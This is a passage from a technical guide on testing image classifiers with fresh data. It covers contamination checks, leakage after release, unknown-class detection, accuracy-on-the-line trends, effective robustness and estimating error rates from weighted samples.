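Users had searched for failures of ViT-H/14 only, so the high error rate for ResNet-50 suggests that the two classifiers share many weaknesses. Domino's figures leave out the many captions that made no sense or didn't mention the right class. Some sensible captions also missed the cause of the errors. For example, Domino suggested "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 got only 10% of new pictures like this wrong.

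The plain descriptions are a weak comparison group, because "a photo of a banana" probably brings up many simple, close-up pictures. Pictures of bananas on other surfaces would better show whether the worktop matters. The pictures were the search tool's closest matches, so the error rates don't apply to all pictures that fit the descriptions.

Testing on pictures from a different source gives more reason to trust the patterns. ViT-H/14 misclassified about 23% of matching pictures from Google Images, compared with 27% of new pictures from LAION-5B. Retraining it on 600 of the pictures AdaVision had found cut both error rates to about 9%. Gao and colleagues also tested the retrained classifier on 19 contrasting descriptions, such as a microwave in a kitchen, to check that it hadn't simply stopped giving the labels it used to overuse. Its accuracy on these didn't fall.

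Newer tools automate more of the search. *HiBug2* (2025) labels visual features before looking for groups with many errors, and can predict failing groups that the test set doesn't contain. Classifiers' performance fell by up to 64.6% on the predicted groups, though the typical drop could be much smaller. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests failure patterns, a multimodal model finds the matching parts of images, and a statistical test checks each pattern. *GH-ESD* works on systems that locate objects within images, and comes with a set of real, expert-labelled failure patterns that developers can use to test similar tools.

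## Checking the new set for contamination

Newly collected examples may already be in the classifier's training data. A photograph posted last month can be a copy of one that has been on the web for ten years, and many classifiers train on web images. Contamination is any overlap that spoils a test, and it can raise or lower the score.

| What overlaps | Usual effect |
| --- | --- |
| Test items or near-copies are in the training data | Score too high |
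| The condition being tested is in the training data | Score right for that condition, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones |
| Known classes are in an unknown-class set | Detectors look worse than they are, sometimes the best ones most of all |
| Developers train on the set after its release | Later classifiers score too high |
| AI-generated items are in a set of supposedly natural ones | Either direction |

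### Finding copies by hash

Copies on the web are rarely identical files, because sites resize and compress what people upload. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when an image is resized or compressed. One common type, the difference hash, shrinks the image to a small grey grid and uses 64 bits to record which cell is brighter in each pair of neighbours. The tester counts the bits that differ between the hash of a test image and that of each training image, and treats a pair with only a few differences as a possible copy.

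Hashing takes little enough computation to use on very large collections. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a hash search of public training sets for images from well-known tests. One training set, Infinity OneVision, had 3,459 samples that matched images in MMBench, a test of image understanding. Another, MMInstruct-QA, had 1,349 matches with MMBench but none with AI2D, a test about diagrams. A developer who combines public datasets can therefore import test items without knowing it. *Bee* (2025) also describes a training set built from public collections, but reports only 29 overlaps with 66,682 test samples.

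Hashes produce false matches when different pictures look alike. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines medical scans, which mostly show the same anatomy in the same position. A common setting, which allows two matching hashes to differ by up to five bits, flagged 93% of the test images in a control collection of chest X-rays and 63% in a collection of brain scans. The researchers instead shrank each scan to 64 × 64 pixels and measured the correlation between scans. In the brain collection, 460 test scans matched a training scan at a correlation of 0.98, and 432 still matched at 0.995. The count would probably have fallen much faster if most of the matches had been different scans that looked similar.

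### Finding copies by embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an image. A suitable network gives a cropped or recoloured copy nearly the same numbers as the original, so comparing embeddings can find copies that hashes miss.

*CleanPatrick* (2025) compared the two approaches on 16,574 images. The researchers set aside the near-copies that one embedding had already found, then ranked the remaining pairs by three other methods. Experts checked 150 of the 5,000 closest pairs from each method. The perceptual hash and a direct comparison of image structure found no further near-copies, but a second embedding found at least 26. A tester who has time for a second search should therefore probably use another embedding.

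Embeddings also put different pictures of the same thing close together, so the tester needs a threshold. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) derives one from the training collection. The researchers took 5,000 of its 1.85 million images, found each one's nearest neighbour in the rest, and set the threshold at the distance within which only 1% of these neighbours fell. They flagged any test image closer than that to a training image. This works badly if the collection contains many duplicates, as web collections often do. The closest 1% may then all be exact copies, which makes the threshold too strict to catch a cropped copy.

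Any threshold will flag some pairs that aren't copies, such as images of two patients taken from the same view, so the researchers inspected the flagged pairs. Checking a sample of pairs just outside the threshold also helps show how many copies the search missed. *FineVision* (2025) compares the public training collection of the same name with 66 public test sets, using embeddings designed for copy detection, and releases the code.

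Text data needs to be checked for reworded items as well as exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to compare four text tests with the training data of Olmo 3, a language model. It found many exact copies and a few reworded copies of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic test, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. The search covered only a random 1% of the data from the main stage of training, so a single copy there had a 1% chance of being found, and an item with 100 copies would still have been missed about 37% of the time.

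### How much near-copies helped CLIP

After finding copies, the tester can score the classifier with and without them. If a share d of the test items are copies, and the classifier gets a share a of the others right, the copies can raise its accuracy by at most d(1 − a). With 3% copies and 50% accuracy on the other items, the increase is at most 1.5 percentage points.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted near-copies of images from six test sets in ImageNet's training data and in LAION-400M. They identified near-copies using CLIP's embeddings and a distance threshold of 0.05.

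| Test set | Images | Near-copy in ImageNet's training data | Near-copy in LAION-400M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 30,000 | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
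| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ObjectNet has no near-copies in either collection, as expected, since people took its photographs on request in their own homes. The original validation set has the most near-copies in ImageNet's training data. These could have raised a 75%-accurate classifier's score on that set by up to 0.7 points, which would make a fresh set look slightly harder than it is.

CLIP did better on drawings that resembled its training images. It correctly classified 35% of drawings with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. But the near-copies may not have caused the difference, because drawings that people often repost may also be especially clear.

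To test whether the similar images were the cause, the researchers retrained CLIP without them. They started with about 201 million images, combining a deduplicated LAION-400M with ImageNet's training set. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet's training set is.

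Removing suspected contamination from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, while accuracy on the other four test sets changed little. Judging by the usual trend, a classifier trained only on ImageNet, with about the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP originally scored about 36 points higher than that, and the deleted images explain only about 5 of those points.

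### When the condition is no longer new

Deleting the closest matches left many other drawings in the training data. CLIP could still have learned how to recognise a sketch of a dog from sketches of cats and horses. To measure how common such images were, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Even after the earlier team had deleted the images most similar to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

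CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when it was trained only on natural images. Much of the advantage that remained after the first experiment therefore probably came from training on images in that style.

A high score on a random sample of new night pictures is good evidence that a classifier works well at night, even if its training data included other night pictures. In that case, though, the score is poor evidence that the classifier would work in a condition missing from its training data. A tester who wants to make that claim has to search the training data for the condition as well as for the test items.

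The test set needs the same check. In several popular sets that supposedly contained only photographs or only renditions, at least 5% of the images were of the other kind.

### LAION-C, distortions that are rare on the web

Distorted images have become familiar too. For years, ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage, was the standard test of whether classifiers could handle distortions absent from their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M by searching for the names of the distortions. They designed six new distortions that should be rare even on the web and applied each, at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes, such as bird and boat.

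The table shows how a large image classifier pretrained on web data performed before and after extra training on pictures with these distortions. Before the extra training, it classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colours | 45% | 81% |
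| Vertical lines | Redraws it in bent vertical segments | 51% | 94% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture and its colours | 70% | 97% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern | 88% | 98% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64% | 90% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other images | 25% | 67% |

The extra training shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, so the low scores can't simply mean that the distortions destroyed that information. Li and colleagues also compared the sets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The distortions in LAION-C are therefore probably much less familiar than blur, although the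 distances don't prove that the training data contain none of them.

For comparison, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best model roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions in the table, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because it uses the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people, and the people had to hurry. Even so, the result is a large change from a few years earlier, when people were much better than models at recognising distorted pictures.

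LAION-C's pictures are deliberately unnatural, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a classifier will fail in real settings. The set is also public, and it will stay useful only if developers don't train on it.

### Known classes in an unknown-class set

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, describe two ways known classes get into an unknown-class set. The class definitions can overlap, as when a set includes hayfields and "hay" is a known class, or a known object can appear by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

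Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein audited the older sets for *In or Out?* (2023) and found that more than half of the images in some sets contained a known class. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives the audit's figures as 59.5% for Places, a set of scenes, and 20% for Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images they checked individually.

A detector that accepts a picture of an aeroplane as familiar is right if "aeroplane" is a known class, but a contaminated test counts this as an error. Let c be the share of the set that contains known classes, f the share of truly unknown images that the detector accepts, and t the share of the hidden known ones that it accepts. Then

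measured error = (1 − c) × f + c × t

With c = 60%, this can reverse the order of two detectors:

| Detector | Unknown images accepted (f) | Hidden known images accepted (t) | Measured error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 90% | 58% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 42% |

Detector A is better than detector B at both parts of the job, yet B gets the better score. People therefore need to check every object in every image, including those in the background, against the full list of known classes. Checking only the images that a detector accepts would bias the result, just as auditing only a classifier's errors does.

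A more basic mistake is to treat a class as unknown when the model trained on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and got an AUC of 0.326, where guessing gives 0.5. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference sample of familiar documents included them. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911.

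A score well below 0.5 is therefore a good reason to check the class list, but a score above 0.5 doesn't rule the mistake out. Two simpler detectors scored 0.555 and 0.634 on the same faulty test, and both scored above 0.92 after the correction.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k, unknown objects among the known

The known-class images in such a test can also be contaminated with objects that belong to no known class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected such images from ImageNet's validation set into a new unknown-class set.

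Two annotators separately examined each of the 2,597 images to which the ReImageNet relabelling had assigned no class. They used a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and lists of classes that might be confused with it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

The check confirmed that 655 images showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. ReImageNet's annotators had explicitly marked 474 of the images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those (42%) did show one, so one round of careful labelling is evidently not enough to build a set of images from unknown classes.

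The next table shows results for the ImageNet classifier EVA-02, with the best of 21 detection methods for each set. The threshold accepts 95% of known images.

| Unknown-class set | Images | Accepted as known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places, uncleaned | 10,000 | 25.3% |
| Textures, uncleaned | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

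The Places result is suspiciously good. If 59.5% of the images contain a known class, the detector must have rejected more than half of those images to accept only 25.3% overall. Many of the known objects may be small or in the background. But picking the method with the lowest score also favours methods that wrongly reject known objects.

The Fi-ImageNet-1k images had already misled ImageNet's annotators, and 55% of them show a close relative of the class in the original label, so the 65% shouldn't be read as a typical error rate for unknown objects. The images are useful for finding failures because, as with ImageNet-O, they came from the same collection process as the known images.

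The failure also seems to come partly from a lack of information about which alternatives to consider. SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images to text, accepted 51% of the images when the researchers gave it a large list of plausible unknown classes to compare with the known ones. It accepted only 6% when they gave it the correct names of the unknown objects.

### Unknown classes that the model has seen before

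A classifier may have seen a class in earlier training even if that class is missing from its list of answers. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O, whose images come from ImageNet-22K, "becomes trivial" for models trained on that larger collection. Many current classifiers first train on ImageNet-22K, often called ImageNet-21K, and then learn to choose among the usual 1,000 classes. Krumpl and colleagues raise the same objection to ImageNet-OOD, a newer set from the same source.

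Detection isn't "trivial" for at least some of these classifiers. EVA-02 trained on ImageNet-21K, but the best detection method for it still accepted 18% of ImageNet-O's images. The final stage of training may discard some of what the model learned about the other classes. But the score still doesn't measure how the classifier would handle an object absent from all of its training.

New photographs avoid part of the problem. Krumpl and colleagues used an industrial sorting machine to take 3.1 million pictures of 444 kinds of small item, mostly food, each of a different physical object. No model could have trained on those pictures before their release, but a model could have trained on other pictures of almonds or wheat. A tester who needs unfamiliar classes therefore has to check the classes as well as the images.

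### Leakage after release

A fresh test set starts to become less reliable when the tester publishes it. People copy the files to other sites and discuss examples along with their answers, and developers then collect those pages as training data. Later classifiers may score higher on the set without being any better at the task.

Dates are the simplest check. If a picture first appeared in June 2026 and a developer stopped collecting training data in March, that data can't include it. Upload dates can mislead, but a reverse image search can help find older copies. The developer's stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, with newer material added later. A system that searches the web while answering needs a separate test with search turned off.

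A stronger check is to keep part of the set private, as Kaggle does to decide its rankings. The tester publishes a random part of the set, holds back the rest, and scores later classifiers on both. Suppose a classifier gets 88% of 900 public items right and 80% of 900 private ones. The gap is 8 points, plus or minus 3.4, and because the split was random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain it. The private items can also leak if the tester sends them to an online service that keeps its inputs. It is safer to run the classifier locally or get the company to agree not to store the items, and to keep the labels private in either case.

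For text, the tester can add a marker string, a long random code, to every file and ask developers to exclude anything containing it from their training data. The tester can also give a language model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the model correctly produces the other 16 hexadecimal characters, it was almost certainly trained on a page with the code, because the chance of guessing them is about 1 in 18 billion billion. That page may not have included the test items, though. A model that fails may still have been trained on the test items, since people often copy examples without the code. Markers work less well for images because many sites strip hidden data from files.

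Some models recognise well-known images. To test for this, the tester can ask who took the picture or what event it shows, and check whether the answer includes correct details that aren't visible. Such details can also come from background knowledge, as with Kimi-K3 and the picture of the Hollywood sign in WildAIGC-Bench. It is best to report the recognised items separately and compare them with new pictures of equally famous subjects, because famous subjects may be easier even when the picture is new.

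### AI-generated items in natural data

A web search for photographs now also returns generated pictures. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, LAION's images range from natural to synthetic, and they count high-quality computer renders as natural. That definition suits a comparison of photographs with drawings, but it wouldn't suit testing a classifier on wildlife in the field. A generated coyote may be unusually easy to recognise because it looks typical, or it may have features of another species, which makes its label doubtful.

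The effect of contamination is easier to predict for a detector of AI-generated media. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of real photographs and catches 80% of generated ones. If 5% of the supposedly real photographs are generated, its measured false-alarm rate will be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%, nearly three times the true rate. A better detector, with the same true false-alarm rate but a higher catch rate, would have an even higher measured false-alarm rate.

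Old photographs are less likely to be AI-generated but more likely to be in the training data. To check that a recent photograph is real, the tester can look for an original camera file, other frames from the same scene or a photographer who will vouch for it. The tester can use an AI detector to choose which items to investigate first, but shouldn't use it to decide which to remove or how to label them.

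The same problem affects commissioned text, because a paid writer may use a chatbot. The tester can ask for drafts or watch some of the writing sessions. Polished wording alone isn't good evidence that a chatbot wrote the text.

### When the training data are secret

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so a tester can't search it. The tester can search public collections such as LAION, but a match shows only that the image was available to developers, not that a particular model was trained on it. Finding no match is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the image, because the developer may have used other sources.

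The developer can run the search instead. The tester can supply hashes of the test images, which reveal little about their content, and ask how many matches there were at several thresholds, which stages of training the search covered, and whether anyone looked at the matches. A report of "no contamination" is hard to interpret without those details.

Without the developer's help, the tester can compare an older and a newer model on items from before and after the newer model's cutoff. The scores in this example are invented. Each period has 900 items, collected in the same way, and the older model's cutoff comes before both periods.

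| Model | Earlier items | Later items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 80% | 78% |
| Newer | 90% | 82% |
| Gain | 10 points | 4 points |

The newer model gained 6 points more on the items it could have trained on than on the others. The margin of error on this difference is about 5 points if the four scores are independent, and usually smaller because both models answer the same items. Contamination could explain the extra gain, but so could greater knowledge of events from the earlier period. Even if the gains had been equal, copies of test items in the training data could have raised the score by an amount too small for this comparison to detect.

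When a model's training data is secret, the surest way to avoid contamination is to make new examples, as Barbu and colleagues did for ObjectNet. A photograph taken after the model was finished can't be in its training data.

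## Interpreting the new score

Suppose a classifier scores 80% on its original test set and 69% on a fresh one. The 11-point drop could mean that this classifier has a particular weakness or that the fresh examples are harder for every classifier. Scoring many classifiers on both sets helps to distinguish these explanations.

### The line between old and new accuracies

Recht and colleagues plotted each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on ImageNetV2. The points lay close to a straight line:

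new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The line predicts a score of 46.4% on the new set for a classifier that scored 60% on the old one, and 68.6% for a classifier that scored 80%. So 20 extra points on the old set correspond to about 22 on the new one. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. For the CIFAR-10 replication, the slope was 1.69.

A slope above one means that better classifiers gained more on the new images than on the old ones, so Recht and colleagues doubt that tuning to the old test set caused the drop. They suggest two reasons why years of tuning did so little harm. Researchers may, in effect, have used the test set in a restricted way that limits overfitting, or standard training may produce too few distinct models for any to get a very lucky score.

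The slope can't rule out tuning that raised every old score equally, because that would lower the whole line without tilting it. The slope is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a harder test set alone can steepen the line.

### Skill, difficulty and the probit scale

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

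Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set follows in three steps:

1. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is below s.
2. Z and τ are independent and normal, so their sum is normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
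3. The accuracy is therefore Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, undoes Φ. It turns an accuracy into a score z, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 84% and about 2 at 98%. On this scale, the accuracy is z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

Now take an old test set with parameters μ₁ and σ₁ and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂. Solving the old set's equation for s and substituting it into the new set's gives

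z(new) = u × z(old) + v

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Neither u nor v depends on the classifier, so all classifiers fall on one line. If the new set is harder on average but has the same spread of difficulty, u is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount of z.

The published scores come close to that. The last column of this table is calculated from them.

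| Test | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
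| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the best classifier lost 2.9 points and the worst lost 12.5, but both lost the same amount of z. The best one looks more robust mainly because its accuracy is close to 100%, where a given increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points. A uniform increase in difficulty would therefore produce a slope well above one, even with a little overfitting. Comparing the z lost by earlier and later classifiers is more informative. On ImageNet, later classifiers lost slightly more z, which could be due to a small amount of overfitting or to a wider spread of difficulty in the new set.

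The choice of scale matters more for today's classifiers. If a classifier has 95% accuracy on the old set, the straight line in percentage points predicts 85% on the new set, while a drop of 0.35 in z predicts 90%. A tester who extended the straight line that far could mistake an ordinary classifier for an unusually robust one.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely such lines occur, using more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in new scores (R² = 0.996) for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on later satellite images. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

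### Effective robustness

A classifier above the line does better on the new set than its old accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls this difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from the old

The line predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2 for a classifier with 80% on ImageNet. If the classifier scores 75%, its effective robustness is 6.4 points.

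Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a training method helps with new conditions in particular or just raises accuracy everywhere. It isn't a good way to choose a classifier for use. A classifier that scores 83% on the old set and 76% on the new is only 4.1 points above the line, but it makes fewer mistakes on both sets.

The study that introduced the measure tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including natural shifts and artificial distortions. It fitted each line to 78 ordinary models on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. Most methods designed to make models robust left them on the line for natural shifts. Effective robustness on artificially distorted images was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

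Some methods put models above the line but lowered their accuracy on the new data. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 points above the line in a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The study calls this change in accuracy relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new data with a method minus accuracy without it. A useful method should raise both relative robustness and the model's height above the line.

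The main exception was training on much more data, but this added only 1 to 2 points on ImageNetV2 for the best models, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. Those results date from 2020. Later models trained on captioned web images have scored much further above the line on some test sets, as CLIP did on drawings.

Training data also seems to determine the trend for language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' losses, which measure how poorly they predict text, across datasets and tasks. The pretraining data determined the relationship between losses, while model size, training settings and even large differences in design generally mattered little. In Miller and colleagues' study, wildlife classifiers pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on camera pictures. A tester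 should therefore draw the line through classifiers whose training data is similar to that of the classifier under test.

It also helps to test a classifier that was never trained on the original collection. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models that had no CIFAR-10 training on both CIFAR-10 and a replication of it. These models' scores dropped on the replication, but by less than those of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop probably comes from learning patterns specific to the original data, and part from the new pictures being harder.

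### When the line fails

The skill-and-difficulty model assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier, which is false when some classifiers rely on a shortcut and others don't. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original images was also a poor predictor of accuracy on images with simple random noise added (R² of 0.44). It was a much better predictor when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images (R² of 0.93).

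A classifier with higher old accuracy can have lower new accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks for the tissue slides many times, with different random starts and training lengths. They also used a method that pushes each copy to rely on different features. For most of the starting networks, the copies with the highest old accuracy did worse on slides from the new hospital than some copies with lower old accuracy. They found similar trade-offs in four of five other datasets.

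Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. It was no longer visible when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for a fixed time and plotted all the starting networks together. A tester who compares only finished, popular classifiers may see their scores fall along a line because those classifiers are alike.

A line that fits the whole set well can also hide a failure in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted sets for groups of examples on which classifiers with higher old accuracy do worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical case from this work, in which chest X-ray models that did better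 overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or centre of the chest.

Wrong labels can produce the same pattern, because a more accurate classifier matches them less often. But the groups Salaudeen and colleagues found were coherent in meaning, so random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain all of them.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) derives the conditions under which a shifted set reveals reliance on a shortcut, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading shifted sets it audited still show the line, which suggests that they don't test for harmful shortcuts. A wildlife classifier that labels animals by their background could stay on the line if the new cameras have similar backgrounds. A tester worried about that shortcut needs pictures that break the usual link between animal and background.

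Other recent results show that the type of shift matters:

- *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that old accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on distorted images. When the classes themselves changed, models with similar old accuracy could perform very differently.
- *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models on detecting unknown classes. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, then declined very slightly. Among good classifiers, accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how well they will flag unfamiliar inputs.
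- *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data from several sources in which the link between source and class changes after training. Accuracy on the worst-performing group in the old data didn't reliably predict the same measure in the new data. That comparison used only five training runs, but the new score changed steadily with the strength of the link. A tester can therefore vary the link on purpose and measure how fast accuracy falls.

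### How class proportions change a score

Classes are often far more balanced in a test set than in real use. In the test by Yu and colleagues, for example, nearly half the images are fake. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of the fakes (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the photographs. Its balanced accuracy is 79%, the average of 60% and 98.43%.

Now suppose a news site uses the same detector on 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are fake. The detector catches 60 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags about 155 of the 9,900 photographs. Only 60 of its 215 alarms, or 28%, are right. This share is the detector's precision. If p is the share of pictures that are fake, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

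precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The class proportions can also change which detector looks better. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Yu and colleagues' results.

| System | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the test set | Precision if 1% are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.57% | 79.2% | 97% | 28% |
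| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.61% | 72.4% | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.72% | 69.4% | 96% | 19% |

MiniMax-M3 has a higher balanced accuracy than GPT-5.6-sol, but when 1% of inputs are fake, its alarms are correct only about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6-sol's. A site that can check many alarms might still prefer MiniMax-M3 because it catches more fakes.

Ordinary accuracy isn't useful here, because a program that called every picture real would be right on 99% of the 10,000 pictures, while Gemini-3.8-Flash would be right on 98%.

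When fakes are rare, precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which a small test can't measure well. Gemini-3.8-Flash wrongly flagged 10 of 638 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.75% to 2.9%. If 1% of images were fake, its precision could be from about 17% to 45%. Someone who expects fakes to be rare should collect thousands of real photographs, even if they can find only a few hundred fakes.

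These calculations also assume that the detector does as well on the site's fakes and photographs as on those in the test. If the fakes are of a different kind, correcting the proportions isn't enough.

Changes in class proportions can also distort the comparison between old and new scores, as they did for Verma's fake-news classifiers. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) plots macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, alongside accuracy because accuracy can be too insensitive when classes are unbalanced. But macro F1 doesn't remove the distortion, because F1 depends on precision, which varies with class proportions.

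### Estimating a failure rate after oversampling hard cases

A tester who oversamples hard cases can still estimate an overall failure rate if they know each example's chance of selection. An example with a 1 in 30 chance stands for 30 examples in the pool, so it gets a weight of 30.

Suppose a biologist has 10,000 unlabelled night pictures that are representative of what the cameras record. The classifier has low confidence on 1,000 of them. The biologist labels a random 300 of those and a random 300 of the other 9,000.

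| Group | Pictures in pool | Pictures labelled | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors in pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 3.33 | 120 | 400 |
| Other | 9,000 | 300 | 3.33% | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | | | 126 | 580 |

The classifier got 126 of the 600 labelled pictures wrong, or 21%, but the estimated error rate for the whole pool is 5.8% (580 / 10,000), with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A simple random sample of 600 would probably have contained only about 35 errors, with a slightly wider margin of 1.9 points.

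Most of the uncertainty comes from the six errors in the second group, because each one counts as 30 in the estimate. If the biologist had happened to find nine, the estimate would have been 6.7%. Labelling more of the confident answers would narrow the interval, though it would turn up few errors.

Every picture must have some chance of being selected. If the biologist had sampled only the low-confidence group, the 400 estimated errors would show that the overall error rate is probably at least about 4%, but not how much higher it is.

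A test set selected for errors cannot provide an error rate if no one recorded the selection probabilities, because each error might represent two similar failures or 2,000. Guessing the weights afterwards would produce an error rate that only reflects the guess.

### Human baselines

A human score shows whether people can do the task from the same information the classifier gets. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year comparing people with classifiers. Trained people first labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 with every class that applied. Five trained people then took the full test, choosing among all 1,000 classes.

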